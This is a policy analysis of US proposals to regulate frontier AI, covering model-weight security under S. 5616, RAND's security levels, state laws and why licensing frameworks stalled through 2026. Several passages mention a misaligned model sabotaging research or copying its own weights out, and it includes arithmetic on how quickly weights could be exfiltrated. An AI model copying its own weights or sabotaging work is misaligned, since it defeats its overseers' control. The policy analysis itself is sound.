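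Officials could not have banned a model simply because its developer broke the cybersecurity standards. A review before release would check compliance with those standards, but the bill allows a ban only if the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risks to national security. Officials might have tried to stretch that ground to cover easily stolen weights, which arguably do pose such a risk. But where the bill tells reviewers to judge a company's mitigation, it refers to preventing dangerous outputs, so the company would have had a good argument against the ban.

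A ban on release would have been an odd remedy for bad security, since the weights would have stayed on the same badly guarded machines. It would have helped only by stopping the company from copying them to more servers for its customers. A court order to fix the security would have made more sense, and an order to pause training until the company had fixed it might have been better still. The bill does not give the office the power to order a pause, though a judge might have granted one as part of the "appropriate relief" that the attorney general could seek.

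#### Unreleased models

A more serious problem is that the bill covers only models "accessible to users in the United States." Read literally, section 7 would not require a developer to protect a finished model until its release. A foreign government would most like to steal unreleased weights, because it cannot yet use the model by opening an account.

The rest of the bill favors a broader reading, under which the duty begins during development. The definition of a developer includes anyone who has merely taken steps to start a training run, and the red-teaming standards apply "during the development and training" of a model. Those provisions would make little sense if coverage began at release. A company's own engineers are also users in the United States, so a court could decide that a model becomes accessible as soon as the staff can run it. The Commerce Department would probably have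 taken the broader view, but a company facing fines of $1 million a day would have had a strong incentive to argue for the literal reading.

A licensing check just before release may come months too late to protect model weights, because they exist from early in a training run and a thief can take them at any point after that. The Romney group seems to have understood this, since its framework lists the cybersecurity duty under development, not deployment. Developers would also have had to notify officials before training, so officials would have known when to start asking about a company's defenses. S. 5616 dropped the notice, leaving the office to depend on whatever reports it could require during development.

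#### Other people's machines

Section 7 applies only to developers, so it would place no duty on a cloud company that stores the weights or a customer that runs the model on its own servers. This gap matters because Mistral's leak in January 2024 came from a customer's employee. A developer could write security rules into its contracts, and CISA could have required it to do so, but the government would still have had no direct way to penalize a careless customer.

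### Copies for the government

S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, would require developers to give their model weights to the Department of Energy on request, but it would not require them to protect their own copies. It also sets no rules for how the department should store the weights it receives, who may use them, or when to delete them.

The department could draw on general federal security rules and its own decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets. The bill also describes the testing as classified. But classifying a test does not automatically classify a company's weights, and the program would bring in outside assessors where feasible, which could mean storing more copies of the weights at more sites, each another target for theft.

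Officials could avoid much of this risk by testing the model on the developer's machines, or by bringing their classified questions to a secure room there. Some tests require direct access to the weights, such as those that measure what a model can do after its safeguards have been trained away, but the testers don't necessarily need their own copy. The bill would allow this arrangement, since it only specifies what the department may request. Adding a sentence that directs the department to prefer it would have been an easy improvement.

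### What a standard could have contained

Section 7 allows CISA to draw on best practices from any "Joint Cybersecurity Information bulletin." At least one suitable document, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), already had that heading, and the sponsors probably had it in mind. Its authors included CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced it on April 15 (NSA, 2024), the day before the Romney group published its framework.

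The agencies recommend encrypting the weights and keeping the keys in a separate protected device, so that a thief who copies the stored file cannot read it. They also recommend requiring two people to act together to get access, keeping the weights on machines in a tightly restricted part of the network, and switching off any communication hardware those machines don't need. Software that connects users to the model should return only the data a task requires.

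Most of this guidance would suit a developer, but the agencies wrote it for organizations that run models built by someone else. A developer's engineers retrain the weights and copy them for experiments, so rules for guarding a finished model do not go far enough. The guidance also sets no security levels or minimum standard. The agencies tell readers to adapt it to their own circumstances, which is sensible but does not help an official decide whether to fine a company.

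#### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* is closer to something officials could have used. It appeared in May 2024, the month after the framework and seven months before the bill. Jeff Alstott, a co-author, had recommended protecting frontier models from theft when he testified before Hassan and Romney in 2023.

*Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and leading AI companies, among others. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee to a military takeover of the building. It sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill and estimates which methods each group could use. The security levels are based on those estimates. If a method is feasible for criminal gangs but not for amateurs, the defense against it belongs at the level meant to stop criminal gangs. Each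 level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | No weights on personal devices, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, a program against insider threats, two independent layers of defense |
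| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, constant supervision of anyone who enters, eight layers |

To meet SL3, a company would have to let its researchers run experiments on a model only through software designed to keep them from copying it, and require more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It would have to keep the weights on dedicated machines, sweep the premises for hidden devices, and watch for unusual behavior by its staff. It would also have to hire an elite outside team to attack its systems, give that team the design and code, and check its suppliers, including the makers of its air conditioners.

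SL5 resembles the protection of a top-secret government program. Except when the model is serving customers, its weights would stay on a network with no outside connection, and even people allowed into the room could not carry out large amounts of data. The company would make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. Engineers could not plug in an outside device, even to fix an urgent fault that had stopped the system. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

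#### Choosing an attacker

CISA would have had to decide which of these attackers a developer must be able to stop, and the bill offers no guidance. The Romney group had warned about hostile governments, so SL3 would have been too low for the group's purpose. SL5 fits the framework's promise to "ensure" that nobody steals a model, but no company could have complied with it. CISA would probably have done best to require SL3 quickly, set a later date for SL4, and reserve SL5 for models with the most dangerous abilities. Section 7 neither prevents nor requires such a schedule.

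Any such choice would have been controversial. RAND's experts largely agreed on which measures belong at the two lowest security levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could do much to slow a top-priority operation by a major power. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

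Limits on how fast data can leave a system caused a heated argument because a popular model has to send out so much data. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy the model and may well get caught. But if a million people are using the model at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, the company has to send out 200 megabytes a second. At that rate, a thief could copy the model in under three hours. The company can make this harder by spreading the service over many machines with a low limit on each, so that the thief has to control a large number of them. Even so, a limit protects a model in a research laboratory much better than a popular product.

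RAND also warned that its levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." A company might work through the list and still overlook a weakness specific to its own systems. Woodrow Hartzog had described a version of this box-checking to Blumenthal and Hawley. A regulator could reduce the problem by judging companies partly on whether hired attackers can steal the weights. Such tests would cost more than reading reports, and the office would have needed to use its optional power to verify the reports.

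The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops the idea further. It assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. The standard is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its models internally than from customers, so it could more easily cut the models off from the internet.

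The 2026 standard also treats a misaligned model as an insider threat, because the model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside systems. Many defenses against spies would also help against such a model, but the standard does not yet include measures designed specifically for it. In 2024, MIRI had asked the Romney group for security rules covering models that try to copy themselves. Section 7 could have accommodated that request, since it directs CISA to safeguard weights without specifying from whom.

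#### Where the companies stand

It is hard to know how much more any of these levels would require of the leading companies than they already do. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate of current security because it is "not publicly stated anywhere." The speaker adds that companies are moving weights into data centers, but researchers sometimes still have them on their own laptops. A company that allows weights on researchers' laptops would not meet even SL2.

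Developers tend to describe particular measures instead of claiming a RAND level. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it mentioned more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for some kinds of access and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It did not claim that these would stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as a state that had singled the company out. The measures seem roughly similar to parts of SL3, but outsiders cannot confirm this. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defenses would help a thief. But a company with poor defenses could give the same reason, which is a good argument for confidential reports to a government office, as S. 5616 proposed.

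### The duties that took effect

Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above the 10^26 threshold to tell the Commerce Department who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures they had taken to protect them. The order did not set a minimum level of security, so a company could comply by accurately reporting weak measures. The reporting requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

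#### Export controls and the defense act

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which put model weights under export control. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It also set security standards for storing controlled weights abroad, going further on overseas data centers than anything Congress had passed. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

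The administration used export controls very differently in June 2026, when it applied them to two models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. In an article on de facto licensing, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, dates the action to June 12 and describes controls on the models but does not mention weights. Restricting who may use a model does little to protect its weights from thieves, who already lack permission to take them.

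Congress passed one relevant provision in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys, including protection of model weights and safeguards against theft and insider threats. It is the closest federal law to section 7 of S. 5616, but it applies through defense contracts, so it binds only developers that sell to the department.

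#### California, New York and Illinois

The states went further in that their laws do not depend on a government contract. KPMG dates the California and New York laws to late 2025 and the Illinois law, which was based on them, to mid-2026. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. The word "unreleased" avoids the ambiguity in S. 5616. But the law lets each company choose its protections, so a developer that chose SL2 and described it honestly would satisfy the part about weights. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the general approach, which trusts companies to design their own risk practices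 and gives public bodies ways to check their claims.

AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is stronger for testing than for security. Outside researchers can find mistakes in published test results, but a company that published its security arrangements in the same detail would help thieves get past them. Companies will therefore tend to publish vague security commitments that are easy to meet.

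The states' rules on reporting theft are also narrower than they first appear. In July 2025, before either bill became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described unauthorized access to weights as a trigger for reporting in both the California and New York proposals. The final California law counts such access as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. New York's version similarly refers to access that causes harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model, the developer might not have to report the theft under that heading until someone was hurt, which would be late to learn of it.

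#### Two federal proposals

The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would remove the condition of harm by defining a critical safety incident to include any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a framework covering the security of nonpublic weights. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, whereas section 7 had no such deadline.

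That version also treats a model's "storage" as a possible source of catastrophic risk. In principle, the secretary of commerce could restrict a developer if unauthorized people were about to obtain its weights, even if nothing was wrong with the model's answers. S. 5616 gave officials no such power. The bill would prevent states from adding their own duties in these areas, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it targets.

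Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who is not the Senator Moran of the Romney group, made a narrower proposal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report a theft of weights, or an attempt that had "a credible prospect" of success. They would also have to report a model that seemed to be trying to copy its own weights out. Reports of similar attempts at several companies would allow the government to warn others.

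To give companies less reason to hide break-ins, Moran's bill would bar officials from using a report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, although they could still act on the report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The government would learn more about thefts than under any of the earlier texts, but the bill would not require developers to secure their weights.

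## Why neither framework became law

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley had not turned their framework into a comprehensive bill when the 118th Congress ended, almost sixteen months after they announced it. The bill they introduced in September 2025, S. 2938, proposed a testing program and treated licensing only as a subject for future advice.

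One part of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework reached the Senate floor. In June 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected.

The Romney group did write a bill, but introduced it too late for it to pass. Romney announced on September 13, 2023, the day Schumer opened his AI forums, that he would not run again, which left him until January 2025. His group published its framework in April 2024 and introduced S. 5616 on December 19. The Senate held its last votes of that Congress early on December 21, and the bill died in the Commerce Committee when the Congress ended. *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation, lists the bill's introduction and no further action. Four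 of the five sponsors were still in the Senate in January 2025 and could have reintroduced it, but the bills that senators fought over in 2026 had other sponsors.

Congress did ban one of the harms on Blumenthal and Hawley's list. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a bill by Cruz and Amy Klobuchar against posting real or fake explicit images of people without their consent. Unlike either framework, the bill was narrow, addressed a familiar harm, and had a lead sponsor who chaired the committee responsible for it.

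### Time and text

S. 5616 went no further after December 19 only because time had run out, and no committee was going to hold a hearing on it over Christmas. The sponsors had taken eight months to turn a two-page outline into a bill, probably partly because they had postponed some of the hardest choices. A senator can support an oversight entity without caring which department houses it, but a bill has to name one. That choice also affects which congressional committees will supervise the work, and their members care a great deal about it.

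Blumenthal and Hawley had almost twice as long but even more to settle, from where the oversight body would sit to how a license would affect lawsuits. The missing text may therefore have resulted from disagreement, or at least unfinished thinking, as much as it contributed to the framework's failure.

Other senators did write AI bills in the same period. John Thune and Klobuchar introduced theirs in November 2023, two months after the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and the Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024. Their bill was easier to write because it relied on an existing department and companies' own assessments, so they did not have to design a licensing system. The committee also approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill on voluntary standards that its sponsors had introduced two days after the Romney group published its framework.

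Both bills had full text, bipartisan support and committee approval, but they lapsed in January 2025. The two frameworks were much more demanding than these bills, so an earlier draft probably would not have been enough to save them.

### The committee in charge

The Romney group had addressed its letter to Schumer's AI working group, which published a roadmap on May 15, 2024. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defense AI innovation and left most regulatory questions to Senate committees.

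Both groups depended on the Commerce Committee, which neither controlled. Blumenthal and Hawley ran a Judiciary subcommittee, where they could question executives but could not move a bill on a new AI regulator through Commerce. Of the Romney group, only Moran had a seat on Commerce. Its chair until January 2025, Maria Cantwell of Washington, was the lead sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act and had little reason to put another, stricter plan ahead of her own. Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed licensing altogether.

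This explanation fits S. 5616 better than the 2023 framework, which was never drafted as a bill that a committee could block. Although a chair can block a bill alone, passing one takes much more support. Cantwell, as chair, got her bill approved in committee but could not get it through the full Senate and the House.

### Companies and open-model advocates

AI lobbying grew quickly while the frameworks were under discussion. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counted 458 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, spent about $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all subjects.

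These figures show how much companies cared about AI policy, but not what they asked for. OpenAI's chief executive had suggested licensing to the Senate, and Microsoft's president had called it indispensable in some cases. Disclosure forms also reveal little about opposition to these two plans, because lobbyists usually identify legislation by its number. The frameworks had no numbers, and S. 5616 existed only for the last two weeks of 2024.

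California's SB 1047 is better evidence of what opponents could do. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to write safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz objected, as did many people who build open models, partly because developers would have needed a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

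Opponents fought SB 1047 even though it did not require a license, so they would probably have fought a federal license at least as hard if one had come close to passing. But no one had to organize a national campaign against a framework that was not a bill. Lobbying may have discouraged senators from going further, which would leave little public trace. The claim that it stopped either framework in 2023 and 2024 is mostly inference.

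### The executive order

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. A senator with other priorities could reasonably have concluded that the administration was dealing with the problem and that Congress could wait for the results.

Little besides the timing supports this explanation. The Romney group published its framework after the order and still wanted a law. If the order had been the main reason Congress had not legislated, its revocation in January 2025 should have made senators more eager to do so, at least those who had relied on it. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill eight months later, but Congress did not pass it.

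### Doubts about licensing

Both groups of senators that proposed licensing later dropped it, which is the clearest sign that licensing itself was a problem. Between April and December 2024, the Romney group replaced it with an optional government review, and in 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal replaced it with mandatory testing. The texts don't explain either change, but senators who thought a license could pass would have had less reason to drop it.

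In 2023, Durbin and Graham both liked the idea of a federal AI agency. But it is much easier to agree on creating an agency than on what it may forbid, and the senators who attended the hearings were not representative of the Senate. Kennedy thought most of his colleagues were not ready to write any such law. The Senate never voted on a licensing requirement, so it is impossible to know how many votes one would have received.

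### After the 2024 election

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order, which they said hindered innovation. After Trump won in November, a bill to create a new federal power over AI companies needed support from a party that had just campaigned against the weaker power in Biden's order. The sponsors of S. 5616 apparently took this into account, since they named their bill for American dominance and addressed the incoming administration. In January 2025, Republicans took control of the Senate, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee.

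Not all Republicans wanted to leave AI alone, however. In 2025 Cruz promoted a plan that used federal broadband money to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill, and even Cruz voted for removal. Many senators were unwilling to stop states from acting while Congress did nothing.

The election helps explain what happened to the frameworks afterward, but it cannot explain why the first one made no progress in the previous fourteen months, when Democrats held both the Senate and the presidency.

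### September 2026

By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal had much of what they had lacked in 2023. The text of S. 2938 had been public for almost a year, AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly warned about existential risk. In a letter to congressional leaders that Solender reported on September 15, the two senators asked for a vote and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

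Senate Republican leaders were not persuaded. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Thune, by then the majority leader, preferred the bill he was writing with Klobuchar, which built on their earlier one. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, saw no proposal close to a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its weekly policy lunch.

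House Speaker Mike Johnson thought that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. The House was about to leave for six weeks. Trump called the warnings a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Hawley was milder. He told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it."

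#### The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar

For a few days, a different bill seemed likely to advance. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it as early as the next week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold described a dispute over how far the bill should go but still called it the most likely vehicle for action that year.

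Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated an unpublished draft that would have let the government block some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, says they disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

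*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed on September 29 that the talks had stalled. The committee would not vote on a bill before the election. Cruz said any vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

#### The bill that Cruz blocked

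The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the main terms. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to:

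- give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner said he had made the request "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress didn't need to act. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest stock offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

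Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges." He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties.

Some of this was fair. The bill did not yet have a number, and passing it by unanimous consent would have created a new regulator very quickly, with no time for amendments. But Cruz also controlled the slower route. He could have scheduled a committee hearing on this bill or on S. 2938, and his own negotiations had produced nothing to vote on.

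Cruz was not the only obstacle to passing AI bills this way. Two weeks earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill* (2026), the Senate had blocked a similar request from John Kennedy, a Republican, to pass his AI Emergency Button Act immediately. In 2023, by contrast, Kennedy had wanted Congress to take small steps.

### What 2026 suggests about 2023 and 2024

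The events of 2026 weaken the explanation that the frameworks failed because they lacked bill text. S. 2938 named a department and set deadlines and fines, yet after a year it had still not received a vote. Those events also weaken the argument that Congress lacked time. The calendar did matter in September, when members wanted to go home and campaign, but a Congress lasts two years, and its members can find time for a bill their leaders want.

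The Commerce Committee's role now looks more important. Cruz had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023, and in 2026 he cancelled a vote on AI, failed to reach a deal with Klobuchar, and blocked Warner. Still, a friendlier chairman would only have gotten S. 2938 out of committee. It would then have needed floor time from Thune, who had his own bill, probably 60 votes, and approval from a speaker and a president who saw no need for it.

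Given that opposition, the turn toward light regulation is the best explanation for why neither framework became law in 2025 or 2026. Supporters of light regulation could also now point to voluntary commitments as a substitute for legislation. On September 29, the day of Warner's request, Trump met executives including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at the White House, where he and the executives signed a set of such commitments. Roll Call reported that the commitments left open the possibility of making them law later. Asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." When reporters asked about legislation, Johnson pointed to the companies' promises of internal and external review.

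Biden's order may have had a similar effect in 2023 by giving members of Congress a federal action to cite while they waited. Its later revocation weakens the case that the order was the main explanation, but the broader idea that executive action takes pressure off Congress has held up fairly well.

The evidence that companies alone stopped regulation seems weaker. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes industry warnings meeting political resistance in Washington. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, but the talks still failed. Trump seemed suspicious of the companies' position. In the post calling AI fears a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

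Companies could still influence which kind of law Congress considered. Reuters' sources on the negotiations included a lobbyist involved in them. A developer may sincerely want one federal law instead of many state laws and also want that law to be weak. Congress can learn little from a company's public support for "regulation" until the company says which bill it would accept.

#### A different argument about power

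By 2026, Cruz, who had opposed licensing in 2023, was negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model. That is milder than licensing, but it suggests that many Republicans could accept some federal control over releases if they trusted whoever exercised it.

Senators increasingly disagreed about who should oversee AI models. Klobuchar wanted government experts to test them, Cruz wanted independent judges, and Warner wanted a board in the Commerce Department. Both frameworks had left open where to put that authority, and disagreement over this later contributed to the failure of other people's negotiations.

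State law later became a second obstacle to a federal bill. Cruz wanted any federal law to address the states' rules, while Cantwell opposed overriding them with a federal standard she considered too weak. This dispute cannot explain why the frameworks failed, because in 2023 there were hardly any state laws on frontier models to override. By 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed such laws, which gave senators who preferred them to a weak federal law a reason to vote no and gave companies a stronger reason to want a federal bill.

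#### Waiting for a catastrophe

Solender points out that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines during crises. In 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, it passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. The Romney group's greatest political handicap may have been that it wanted a law to prevent disasters that had not happened, involving models that did not yet exist. Blumenthal and Hawley could point to more familiar harms, but those did not create the urgency of a crisis.

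McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate after the break-ins of 2026, though not necessarily soon. Even Schatz, a cosponsor of Warner's bill, was prepared to wait. He told reporters that the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI occurred before the election. Otherwise, he thought, it could take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

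### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take over the committees in January 2027. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites an Associated Press count of at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands.

AI was an issue in the campaign, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Voters restricted data centers in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Pro-AI political groups and Elon Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars, according to the summary, and got almost nothing for it. Much of that money presumably went to Republicans for reasons unrelated to AI, so the total does not measure spending against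 regulation. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

Hashim's early estimate gave Democrats as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. With those seats and every Democrat voting yes, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim nevertheless predicted that a frontier AI bill would pass in the first months of 2027 and thought Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America.

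Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee, which would remove one of the main obstacles of 2026. In October she published her own plan, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under her plan, NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would check the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies complied. The plan also covers loss of control, which the Romney group left out.

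Cantwell's plan is a six-point framework with no bill text. A committee aide said it could become more than one bill and that the penalties would "have to come out during discussions." Blumenthal and Hawley were at much the same stage in September 2023. Cantwell has more experience with AI bills than they had, and probably the right committee too, but she still has to settle many of the details they left open.

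Senate Democrats were also debating how to move quickly in the new Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu had privately suggested one for the House before the election. Such a committee could bring together members who now work on AI in Commerce, Judiciary, Homeland Security and other committees. It could also cause delays, since the Senate would first have to agree on its members and powers, and existing chairs usually dislike giving up jurisdiction.

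Hawley and Blumenthal both have years left in their terms, so they can reintroduce S. 2938 if it lapses in January.
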